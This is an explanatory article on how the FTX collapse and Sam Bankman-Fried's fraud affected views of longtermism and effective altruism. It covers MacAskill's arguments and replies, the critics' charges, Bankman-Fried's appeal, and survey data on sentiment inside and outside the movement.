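# How the FTX collapse changed views of longtermism

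## Longtermism and FTX's money before the collapse

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. It developed within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the best ways to help others and act on them. In 2022, longtermism's best-known funder was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a year later a jury found that Bankman-Fried had defrauded its customers and investors of billions of dollars. Many readers had first learned of longtermism and Bankman-Fried together, sometimes from the same magazine article, about three months before the bankruptcy.

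### The argument

EA took shape in Oxford around 2010 and focused at first on global poverty. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to the charities they think do the most good. Longtermism came later and is only one part of the movement. Someone can pay for malaria nets or campaign against cages for hens on EA grounds and still think longtermism is a mistake.

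MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) builds the case in three steps.

1. Future people matter. If a hiker leaves broken glass on a path and a child steps on it, the cut is just as bad whether the child comes along next week or in a hundred years.
2. There may be very many of them. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If humanity lasts that long and the population stays near its present size, some eighty trillion people are still to come, ten thousand for everyone alive now.
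3. We can affect how their lives go. We might prevent human extinction, or shape values and institutions that will then last for a very long time.

The second step is mostly arithmetic based on a guess about how long humanity will last. People disagree more about the other two. On the first, someone can accept that a future child's pain counts as much as anyone's and still deny that it is a loss if the child never exists. On that view, extinction is bad mainly for the people who die in it, and most of the eighty trillion are left out of the sum. The third step is disputed because it is very hard to know which acts today will do good in ten thousand years, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Longtermists usually answer by pointing to events that nobody could undo. This is why they talk so much about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential.

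Longtermism treats the long-term future as one key priority among others, while strong longtermism claims that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in our most important choices today. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defend the stronger claim in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Their argument relies on expected value, the sum of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a $10 million grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and extinction would cost eighty trillion future lives. In expectation, the grant saves 80,000 lives at $125 each, compared with several thousand dollars per life for the best global health charities.

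Nobody can measure a chance of one in a billion. If the true figure is one in a trillion, the cost per life rises to $125,000, and malaria nets save lives for far less. Greaves and MacAskill also discuss this worry about tiny probabilities. Philosophers had raised all of these objections in print before FTX failed, and none depends on who funded the research.

### From a lunch to an exchange

In 2011 MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. One of its early suggestions was "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job and donating much of the salary. The reasoning was that a charity can usually find another employee, but a banker who donates half a salary may pay for several employees the charity could not otherwise afford.

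MacAskill put this idea to Bankman-Fried over lunch in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2012. Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who cared about farm animals and was thinking of working for an animal charity. Instead he became a trader at the firm Jane Street. In 2017 he founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and in 2019 he founded FTX, where Alameda became the largest customer. FTX advertised during the Super Bowl and hired the quarterback Tom Brady and the comedian Larry David to endorse it. Reynolds (2022) noted in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that Bankman-Fried tried to brand himself as the world's "most generous billionaire".

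Effective altruists saw Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune as a success for their own advice. He had heard the argument for earning to give as a student, acted on it, and within ten years had billions to give away.

### The Future Fund

The FTX Foundation, the philanthropic arm of Bankman-Fried's companies, began funding longtermism on a large scale in February 2022, when it opened the FTX Future Fund. In its launch post, the fund described its purpose as making grants and investments for ambitious projects "to improve humanity's long-term prospects". The team planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle spend up to $1 billion.

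Nick Beckstead, whose doctoral thesis had argued for the overwhelming importance of the far future, was chief executive. He worked with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill, and Avital Balwit joined them later. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money. The launch post also thanked his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh for major contributions; all three later pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against him.

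*EA Updates for April 2022* (2022) estimated that $100 million a year would put the fund on a similar level to Open Philanthropy, until then the largest funder of EA projects. The comparison fits longtermist grants better than total giving, because Open Philanthropy was already giving several hundred million dollars a year across all its causes. Even so, a second funder of that size had appeared within a few weeks.

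The list of interests began with developing artificial intelligence safely and reducing catastrophic biological risks, followed by better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers, and EA itself. One reader on the EA Forum, the movement's main online discussion site, was surprised to see economic growth and pointed out that EA had generally preferred more targeted ways to improve the far future. The team replied that it had "a more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as AI and biology.

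The Future Fund planned to move quickly. Its team wanted "bold and decisive tests" of ways to give away money at scale and looked for projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The first open call closed on 21 March, three weeks after launch, and brought in about 1,700 applications for a team of four to review. One commenter worried that so few people, judging so many short proposals so quickly, would rely on the applicants' eminence. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022) announced a second route, regranting, in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* on 28 February. The fund gave outside people budgets from which they could recommend grants.

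University offices had trouble with the paperwork. Several commented on the launch post to ask for the foundation's legal name and address, and an administrator at the University of California, Irvine, had been unable to confirm its charitable tax status. These were routine questions, and reading them as early warnings would be hindsight.

By September 2022 the fund had committed roughly $160 million. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry gives a lower figure, around $100 million in grants made. Part of the difference may be money promised but not yet paid, since many grants were still outstanding when FTX failed. Recipients included the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs much of the movement's common infrastructure; the statistics website Our World in Data; HelixNano, a company developing a Covid vaccine; Lightcone, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong; and academics.

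### August 2022

MacAskill's book came out in the United States on 16 August 2022, when the Future Fund was less than six months old, and received publicity that few works of moral philosophy get. *The New York Times* ran his guest essay "The Case for Longtermism", *The New Yorker* published a long profile of him by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, and *Time* put effective altruism on its cover. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter, calling it a close match for his philosophy.

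Before the August 2022 coverage, longtermism was a term used by philosophers and people already involved in EA. Its link with FTX was familiar on the EA Forum by the spring, where Lindmark (2022), posted on 17 March, was titled *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism*. The August coverage introduced that link to a general audience. Articles about the movement discussed its new money as well as its ideas, and much of that money was Bankman-Fried's. MacAskill was connected to both. He had suggested to Bankman-Fried ten years earlier that he earn to give, he was now on the team that gave away Bankman-Fried's money, and he was the public face of longtermism, the idea that guided the giving.

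None of the arguments in William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* depend on Bankman-Fried. But a newcomer who read about longtermism in the summer of 2022 could easily have associated it mainly with MacAskill and Bankman-Fried. FTX collapsed that November, about twelve weeks after the book came out.

### The collapse

Bankman-Fried told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate from the company's own money. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York explained in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* that this was false. On his orders, colleagues changed FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited amounts. Alameda took billions of dollars of customers' money this way, and Bankman-Fried used it for investments, political donations, property and repaying Alameda's loans.

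Then the cryptocurrency market crashed in 2022. Alameda's net assets fell from $40 billion to $10 billion, according to ABI's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), a case summary from the American Bankruptcy Institute. In early November the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX could not pay them. What followed, in order:

- 10 November 2022: the Future Fund team resigned.
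- 11 November 2022: FTX filed for bankruptcy, with a new chief executive in Bankman-Fried's place.
- December 2022: the Bahamian authorities arrested Bankman-Fried at the request of the United States and extradited him.
- November 2023: a New York jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy.
- 28 March 2024: Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit over $11 billion.

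Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

Reynolds reported on the morning of Friday the 11th that the team had resigned the day before, though some accounts date the resignation to the 11th. In a statement on the EA Forum, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and their colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" behind the fund. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders and said they expected many committed grants to go unpaid. According to ABI's summary of a later Reuters report, researchers at leading universities were left without money they had been counting on. Others were trying to return their grants before anyone could order them to.

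The comments under the resignation post soon turned to who had known what. In 2018, months after Alameda opened, a large part of its staff had left at once. One of them recalled that nearly all of the early profit from an arbitrage trade in Japan had been lost to bad trades and mismanagement. The same person remembered telling at least a handful of people at the time that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell, and supposed they had taken it as exaggeration. Another former employee agreed about the appetite for risk but saw "no elaborate conspiracy". A commenter from Lightcone had warned many colleagues about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty but had accepted the Future Fund's grant anyway, believing it is all right to take money from people whose values one thinks are bad. Nobody this commenter had talked to expected widespread fraud.

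People gave these accounts from memory just after the collapse, some of them anonymously, and the accounts conflict. They make it likely that several people in EA distrusted Bankman-Fried years before 2022. They are much weaker evidence that anyone outside his companies knew about the theft.

### The legal position in late 2026

Bankman-Fried appealed, and on 12 June 2026 the federal appeals court in Manhattan upheld his conviction, sentence and forfeiture. He had complained that the trial judge kept out evidence that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually get their money back. The court answered that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (quoted in ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026).

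Most customers with approved claims have got money back. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) gives cumulative payments of 105% on those claims. That figure overstates how well customers did, because the bankruptcy court valued each holding at its price on 11 November 2022, near the bottom of the market, and customers who had held bitcoin missed the later rise. Some of the recovery was luck, since FTX had bought a stake in the AI company Anthropic. White, in the newsletter *Citation Needed*, notes that this investment became lucrative after the bankruptcy and helped substantially to repay customers.

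Bankman-Fried's two remaining routes are a presidential pardon and the Supreme Court. Days before the ruling, Grinstein (2026) found his pardon application in the Justice Department's database (*Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon*). On 10 September he petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a prosecution of this kind and whether the forfeiture is constitutional (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*). The government had until 16 November to respond, and in late October the docket listed no date for a decision on whether to hear the case. In an interview with *The Economist* at the federal prison in Lompoc on 20 October, Bankman-Fried still maintained his innocence and called the collapse "a run on the bank".

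## The charge against longtermism, and MacAskill's replies

Critics made three separate charges after FTX collapsed, often within a single article. The first is that someone who calculates expected value over an enormous future can excuse almost anything, including fraud. The second is that EA's leaders ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried because his money served their cause. The third is that longtermism flatters rich donors and draws attention away from people who are suffering now. Evidence for one charge does little to support the others. For example, if MacAskill had ignored every warning, that would be a good reason to keep him off boards but not a reason to think that future people matter less.

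### Fraud for the sake of the future

Émile Torres, one of longtermism's most vocal critics, made the charge about reasoning nine days after the bankruptcy, in Salon's *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about “longtermism”* (2022). Torres was mainly attacking strong longtermism. If the future could contain 10^58 digital people, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated, and if ends justify means, it is hard to name a harm that such a future could not outweigh. Torres thought Bankman-Fried might have concluded that a little fraud was acceptable.

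The article's starkest example comes from Olle Häggström, who is broadly sympathetic to longtermism. In it, the head of the CIA tells the president that someone in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity, but nobody knows who or where this person is. A president who takes the arithmetic literally may decide to kill everyone in Germany.

Bankman-Fried had already given a simpler example in January 2022, when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him for Conversations with Tyler (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, 2022). Cowen asked whether a Benthamite, someone who wants to maximise total happiness, should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance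 that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

Bankman-Fried first checked that the two Earths were in separate universes, because otherwise people might have colonised the second one anyway. He then accepted the hypothetical's terms. Cowen objected that playing repeatedly would end in nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence".

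The game starts with one Earth. Each win doubles the number of Earths, and a single loss ends the game. After *n* rounds, there are 2^n Earths with probability 0.51^n, and otherwise none. The expected number of Earths is 2^n × 0.51^n, or 1.02^n, which grows by 2% every round.

| Rounds | Earths if every bet wins | Chance that anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
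| 2 | 4 | 26% | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 840 | 1.22 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 in 706,000 | 1.49 |
| 35 | about 34 billion | 1 in 17 billion | 2.00 |

By round 35, the expected number of Earths has doubled, but there is almost certainly nothing left. The gambler also never gets a reason to stop, because even with 1,024 Earths, the next bet looks 2% better than keeping them, just as the first bet did.

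It takes very little to refuse. If a second Earth is worth less than about 96% of the first, the opening bet already fails. So the game depends on some quite specific assumptions, and getting from the game to fraud takes more:

1. Twice as much good is exactly twice as valuable, however much good there is already.
2. The right choice is the one with the highest expected value, however unlikely the good outcome.
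3. A gambler may stake what belongs to other people without asking them.
4. The prize is the whole future of humanity, and not something smaller.

The case for playing Cowen's game requires only that a win exactly doubles the value at stake and that the player maximizes expected value. The calculation is the same if the stakes are money for malaria nets instead of Earths. Justifying fraud also requires permission to gamble with other people's property. Longtermism only makes the prize larger. Someone can care a great deal about people living ten thousand years from now and still refuse both to play Cowen's game and to steal. Strong longtermism is more vulnerable to the charge because Greaves and MacAskill's case for it relies on expected value, but that case doesn't give permission to steal either.

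At the sentencing in March 2024, Judge Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried was willing to bet "the continued existence of life on earth" on a coin toss. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, set the remark beside the podcast interview in which Bankman-Fried accepted such a bet. Accepting the bet on a podcast doesn't prove that he ran FTX the same way. Bankman-Fried's defence has been that he stole nothing, so he has never confessed to stealing for future generations.

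### The warnings

A week after the bankruptcy, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported that people in the movement had doubted him for years. In March 2023, TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* gave a detailed account.

In April 2018 four Alameda executives called Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley and asked him to resign. In a planning document that TIME saw, they accused him of "gross negligence", of "misreporting numbers" and of failing to tell investors about poor results. They offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he refused. He refused the next day, and all four left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

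At least three people then cautioned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, according to TIME, which relied on emails and four people who knew about the conversations. Tara Mac Aulay, who had co-founded Alameda after running the Centre for Effective Altruism, was among those who gave warnings. Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy also heard warnings. In one email, a senior figure in EA recalled that MacAskill had dismissed the worries as "rumor". Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, was with Mac Aulay during a phone call with MacAskill in late 2018, and told TIME that he had taken Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay.

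Four years later the Future Fund gave about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill. One of his former colleagues told TIME that the leaders' motive was "greed for access to a bunch of money, but with a philosopher twist".

There is good evidence that people warned EA's leaders, but the evidence about why the leaders did nothing is much weaker and consists mostly of what anonymous colleagues supposed. TIME made clear that nobody accused EA's leaders of a crime, that none of the people who complained had warned of specific crimes or foreseen a fraud on this scale, and that prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, after the walkout. A former Alameda employee similarly argued in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that those who quit before FTX existed could have had no first-hand knowledge of its improper dealings with Alameda.

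That is a fair defence against the accusation that EA's leaders should have predicted the theft, but a poor defence of their decision to hold Bankman-Fried up as an example. His own executives said he lied to investors, which was reason enough not to praise him, even without foreseeing an $8 billion fraud.

Longtermism plays a modest part in all this. TIME suggested that the leaders may have felt they were choosing between a dubious donor and millions of dollars that could help save humanity's future. A hospital or an opera house can face much the same choice. In Vox, Dylan Matthews blamed EA's immature culture rather than longtermism itself. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, described that culture to McBain (2023) for the *New Statesman* article *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion*. She said that people who felt uneasy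 about a decision that bothered nobody else could easily conclude that they weren't clever or dedicated enough to understand it.

### Rich donors and present suffering

The complaint that EA suits the rich is much older than FTX. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan argued in 2015 that the movement studied power only to get closer to it. FTX gave the complaint a far bigger audience. In November 2022 Táíwò and Stein, in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, warned that EA could end up as "a lab and playground for wealthy donors". Timothy Noah searched the EA Forum for The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* and found five posts on economic inequality, 39 on blockchain technology and 205 on the welfare of wild animals. The lack of posts on inequality does suggest a blind spot, but the many posts on wild animals don't fit well with the theory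 that EA picks its causes to please billionaires.

McBain focused on longtermism's effect on people alive now. In 2021 MacAskill had given 10^24 as a reasonable estimate of the number of future people. Using figures like that, he calculated that $100 spent on preparing for pandemics could add 200 million future lives, while $100 spent on malaria prevention saves 0.025 of a life. McBain cited an analysis by *The Economist* that found 40% of EA's funding was going to longtermist causes by 2022.

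Bankman-Fried's own grants also probably took nothing from the global poor, since he had told *The New Yorker*, as Torres pointed out, that he was never interested in helping them. Prosecutors alleged that some of his charitable giving came from FTX customers' money, which is a different and worse problem.

Alice Crary's essay *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), published in *Radical Philosophy*, makes the most thorough version of the charge. Crary thinks longtermism raises money so easily because it doesn't question where the money comes from. It treats a billionaire who might otherwise have to answer for an unjust economy as one of humanity's rescuers. Crary thinks longtermists also avoid questioning the economic system when they discuss climate change. MacAskill and Toby Ord ask whether warming could end humanity, conclude that it probably wouldn't, and rank it below AI and engineered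 pathogens, although it is already killing people. The remedies they discuss, such as clean energy and emissions agreements, would leave the economic system as it is.

This criticism rests on an objection to longtermists' method of adding up wellbeing from an impartial standpoint, as if from outside the world. Crary argues that nobody can recognise an injustice from that standpoint, because doing so requires knowing who did what to whom and what keeps the arrangement going. Some effective altruists answer that they can evaluate a protest movement in the same way as a vaccine. Crary replies that the evaluation will miss whatever the movement is protesting about. This disagreement extends well beyond longtermism.

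Crary's essay also has almost nothing to do with FTX, and none of its arguments depends on Bankman-Fried's conduct. Crary calls the suspected fraud "a sideshow to the main event" and says that longtermism would be just as corrupt if everyone involved obeyed the law. The collapse made people more willing to listen to Crary but gave them little new reason to agree.

### How MacAskill had vouched for Bankman-Fried

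An employee of Forethought, a research organisation linked to MacAskill, compiled a list of what MacAskill had said about Bankman-Fried before the collapse. On the economist Steven Levitt's podcast, MacAskill recalled his old "corruption worry", the fear that high earners would lose their ideals. He said this didn't seem to be happening and that Bankman-Fried was the biggest success story. In a post about EA's new wealth, he wrote that it was "awesome" that Bankman-Fried was a vegan and drove a Corolla.

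Journalists have often quoted MacAskill's remark on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2022 that he was "remarkably aligned with Sam". The remark is a little milder in context. The host had asked whether he and Sam Bankman-Fried disagreed about anything. MacAskill said they agreed that many ordinary events can affect the far future indirectly, and that they disagreed most about caution, with Bankman-Fried the more gung-ho.

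In the same conversation, MacAskill argued that altruists should take more risks than selfish people, because a second million is worth less than the first to someone who keeps it but may do about as much good when given away. Bankman-Fried had given FTX a 20% chance of success when he founded it, and MacAskill thought even a fifth of the resulting fortune was better than a career at Jane Street. This is close to the reasoning in Cowen's game. But a founder who takes such a gamble and fails loses mainly his own time and his investors' money, which they knowingly put at risk, whereas FTX's customers had not agreed to risk their money.

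When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered by text to introduce him to Bankman-Fried, whom MacAskill called "my collaborator". Musk asked, "You vouch for him?" MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well. A lawsuit over the purchase later made the messages public, and TIME printed them.

In April 2024, MacAskill explained on the EA Forum why he had introduced Bankman-Fried to Musk. Bankman-Fried had thought Twitter would be a good investment, which would give him more money to donate, and that a blockchain could help with content moderation. MacAskill had no strong view on either idea and just wanted the two men to talk. He was in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half of his fortune, a gift that would have been worth over $100 billion. This explains the introduction,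 but not why MacAskill replied "Very much so!" when he had spoken to several unhappy former Alameda staff.

### From the thread to the podcasts

MacAskill first responded on 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, in a long Twitter thread that he then copied to the EA Forum. He thought it more likely than not that FTX's leaders had used customers' deposits to rescue Alameda. If so, he wrote, they had abandoned the principles of effective altruism, and he did not know whether he felt more rage at Bankman-Fried or more "sadness and self-hatred". He pointed to passages in his own book and in Ord's that reject doing harm for a greater good, and told anyone who felt like an exception to the rule that they were fooling themselves. He also conceded to critics that he had probably been wrong to consider fears about people misusing EA's ideas speculative.

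Readers on the Forum soon replied asking for fewer feelings and more facts about MacAskill's role, and waited about seventeen months for them. He did not answer TIME's detailed questions and declined McBain's request for an interview. McBain found one public comment, from June 2023, in which MacAskill said that "even in hindsight" he had had no reason to suspect fraud.

MacAskill later explained his silence. His lawyers at first opposed any public statement before January 2023, then extended the delay. By March he had a blog post ready, but Effective Ventures, the parent body of the Centre for Effective Altruism, had by then hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its links with FTX. Mintz feared that his account would influence other witnesses, and he recalled the firm saying that the draft had nearly made it consider resigning. The investigators finished in December 2023, and he recorded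 his interviews the following March. He still felt "pretty clueless" about what he should have done.

These reasons are probably true, and any lawyer would have said the same. But his silence left TIME's report as the main public account of what he had known, and he was a philosopher who had just stressed in his thread how much his movement cared about honesty.

In April 2024 MacAskill discussed FTX on podcasts with Sam Harris and Spencer Greenberg, and added long comments on the Forum. Harris suggested that the fraud was either a con from the start, with EA as the cover, or a series of calculated bets that finally went wrong. MacAskill rejected both explanations, arguing that a con man would hardly have courted regulators and reporters, and that the fraud made no sense as a calculation. He blamed hubris and an unusual appetite for risk, which he described as an attitude rather than the result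 of a calculation.

MacAskill said that he had heard about the 2018 split only afterwards, and that people had described Bankman-Fried to him as reckless and a bad manager. One reader noticed that TIME's sources remembered telling him about dishonesty as well. MacAskill also said that he had contacted the person involved in the supposed threat, who agreed that the call had been heated but did not think he had meant to intimidate anyone. He remembered the call as being about something other than Alameda, which conflicts with the other version.

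He also argued, by analogy, that even if everyone else drives at 35 in a 30 zone, effective altruists should now drive at 30 because people will be watching them. A commenter objected that most effective altruists had been driving perfectly well, and that the problem was one man doing 60 while the people who saw him said nothing.

### Could concern for present people justify the same extremes?

MacAskill told Harris that longtermism wasn't to blame, because someone who cared only about people alive today could justify the same extreme behaviour. This is his most important claim about the ideas themselves, and it can be tested with numbers.

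A gambler who held $8 billion of other people's deposits and wanted to spend it on malaria nets could save 2 million people at $4,000 a life. Betting all of it on a 51% chance of doubling the money would save 2.04 million in expectation, which is 40,000 more, but with a 49% chance of saving nobody. The gambler needs no opinion about future generations to make this bet, so MacAskill is right that a fraud like FTX's doesn't require longtermism.

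Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, has gone further, arguing that a donor has a better excuse to gamble for more money if it is for the global poor than if it is for longtermist projects. Charities for the global poor can absorb a great deal of money before additional donations do less good, while good longtermist projects run out sooner. Even a donor to the poor eventually loses this excuse. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so after a few wins the donor could fund every available chance to save a life for $4,000.

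Häggström's case is different because longtermism changes the answer, provided that the president also accepts expected value without limits and recognises no rule against mass killing. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8,000 lives, far too few to justify killing Germany's 84 million people. Adding MacAskill's eighty trillion future people raises the expected loss to 80 million, about as many as the attack would kill. With 10^24 future people, it rises to a billion billion, and expected value strongly favours the attack.

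So MacAskill's claim holds for financial crime but fails for the worst cases that Torres had in mind. The remaining safeguard in those cases is his rule against doing harm for a greater good, and its strength depends largely on why someone accepts it. In his 2024 comments, he stressed that the consequences give people very strong reasons to act with integrity, since dishonesty usually backfires. That argument should persuade most people, but it is less likely to persuade someone who is confident in his own calculations and thinks his case is an exception.

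Todd had written about that kind of person in early 2023. He still believed in EA's core ideas, and he thought FTX would have happened without longtermism, because Bankman-Fried would have given to animal welfare instead. He also didn't think the fraud was a good bet by the founders' own standards, since they were likely to get caught and do huge damage. But he had become more worried about what he called an "aggressive optimizing" style, in which people trust their own narrow view of things and act on it ambitiously even when that breaks important norms. He wrote that this style combines badly with a radical worldview, which can encourage it or help to rationalise it. His examples of such worldviews were longtermism, utilitarianism, radical socialism and deep ecology.

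Todd conceded more than MacAskill did. He accepted that EA may attract dangerous people as well as fail to stop them, and he proposed acting as though more than one in a hundred members were dangerous. He also wanted the movement to be less welcoming to proud, gung-ho utilitarians. His account of FTX is more believable than one in which Bankman-Fried worked out the value of the far future and then decided to steal. Todd treated whether an idea is true and whether it is safe to promote as separate questions, and FTX had made him less sure about the second.

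## What surveys and participation figures show

Most surveys after the collapse were about effective altruism (EA), and only a few measured opinions of longtermism. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the EA movement, ran nearly all of the surveys.

### The public and students

Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* surveyed 6,130 American adults in April 2022, seven months before the bankruptcy, and provides a baseline for the public. About 19% claimed to have heard of EA, but most were probably mistaken. People often think they know a term because they recognise the words in it. In one check, over 12% claimed to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a phrase the researchers had invented. Rethink Priorities therefore also asks people to explain EA in their own words, and uses their answers to judge whether they have come across it.

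It repeated the exercise in October 2023 for *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, a reply to a YouGov poll in which 22% had claimed familiarity. It has since run two rounds of a larger survey, Pulse, reported in *Pulse 2024* and the second Pulse report (2025).

| Date of survey | American adults | Claimed to know of EA | Really seemed to know of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 2.6% |
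| October 2023 | about 1,300 | 16% | 1–3% |
| July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | under 1% to 2% |
| February–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | under 1% to 2% |

The ranges reflect stricter and looser ways of judging the answers. Small changes are hard to detect at such low levels, but a year of headlines about Bankman-Fried clearly did not make EA widely known. Far more people know of him than of the movement. In early 2025, 20% of American adults claimed to have heard of Bankman-Fried and 16% of FTX, both slightly lower than the previous summer. Most people who remember the fraud don't know what EA is, so they can't hold it against the movement.

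Ben West, then interim managing director of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and colleagues collected the early results in June 2023 in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*. Rethink Priorities had surveyed the public again in February and March 2023, though West and colleagues gave no sample size. Among respondents who knew of EA, about 99% did not mention FTX, and attitudes toward EA were still positive and may even have improved.

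The few people who know of both EA and FTX think worse of EA than people who know only of EA. In early 2023 they rated it about 1.5 standard deviations lower, a very large but very uncertain gap. In the 2024 round of Pulse, nine people mentioned FTX when explaining what EA was. All nine viewed EA negatively, and they made up over half of everyone with a negative view. These numbers are small because only about 70 people in the whole sample seemed to know of EA. In the 2025 round, people who knew of FTX gave EA an average rating of about 4.4, against 5.6 from those who didn't. Even so, at least 65% of the people who really knew of EA viewed it favourably.

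EA has recruited mainly among students and graduates, so campus opinion matters more to it than national opinion. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink Priorities interviewed university students, 233 of whom had come across EA. Of these, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA meant or where they had first heard of it. West and colleagues originally reported 18, but five of those students had never encountered EA. In May 2023, CEA also asked organisers of university groups how worried they were about their image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Two organisers mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

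A student could easily have thought less of EA because of FTX without mentioning it in reply to either question. One commenter on West's post suggested asking people whether they had any concerns about EA. Others wanted surveys of AI researchers and the San Francisco technology scene, where many more people know of the movement. West had heard that people who work in policy were unusually alarmed, but had no data on them.

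### Inside the movement

People already involved in EA took the collapse much harder. Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,312 of them in December 2022 for its *FTX Community Response Survey Results*. On a 10-point scale, their average satisfaction with the EA community was 0.54 points lower than they remembered it being at the start of November, and the median fell from 8 to 7. West and colleagues summarised this as a fall of 0.5 to 1 point, to about 7.5, although a later Rethink Priorities report gives the average after the collapse as 6.99.

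The half-point drop is an average that includes many people whose satisfaction didn't change. Of the 951 people who gave both ratings, 43% were less satisfied than before, 53% were equally satisfied and 4% were more satisfied. A reader of West's post pointed out that averages on scales like this nearly always fall between 7 and 9.5, since anyone who would rate the community at 3 has probably left it.

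The same survey asked about trust and about what had gone wrong:

- 31% had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leaders.
- 38% were less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly.
- 58% had new concerns about EA's central organisations, 55% about the community and its norms, and 48% about the leaders of those organisations.
- 25% had new concerns about EA's principles or philosophy, while 66% did not.

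In the first weeks, members mostly blamed the people and institutions and still accepted the ideas. They answered the survey before TIME reported the warnings about Bankman-Fried in March 2023. One member guessed that month that the results would have been significantly worse if the survey had been run then.

Rethink Priorities measured satisfaction a year later, between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, and published the results in March 2024. The 398 respondents' average satisfaction was 6.77, lower than just after the collapse. But they remembered being even less satisfied in late 2022. They may have misremembered, or they may have been thinking of early 2023, when more was known. In the second case, satisfaction kept falling for a while after the first survey and then recovered a little.

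In this follow-up, 39% of respondents had become less engaged with EA over the past year and 29% had become more engaged. While 46% wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, 41% thought EA had a leadership vacuum. Only 4% had stopped working on EA projects and 3% had stopped donating to them. Both figures are probably too low, because people who had left EA entirely were unlikely to answer.

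Average satisfaction in the EA Survey was 7.26 in 2020, 7.16 in 2022 and 7.11 in 2024. These averages barely show the fall in satisfaction after the FTX collapse, because the 2022 figure combines answers from before and after it.

### What people did

West and colleagues concluded that the crash "hasn't, overall, impacted sentiments toward EA very much", but acknowledged that it had hurt trust in leaders. In October 2023 an anonymous writer on the EA Forum disputed that conclusion using figures on people's behavior, mostly from public dashboards.

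New pledges to Giving What We Can were about 70% below their 2022 rate. The monthly EA newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 until the collapse, then lost 153 a month from December 2022 to September 2023. From its start in 2017 until November 2022, EA Funds, which collects donations and passes them on as grants, had more donors each month than in the same month a year earlier. The number then fell, and by September 2023 it was about 20% lower than a year earlier. The number of people logging in to the EA Forum each month more than doubled in the year to October 2022, then stopped growing.

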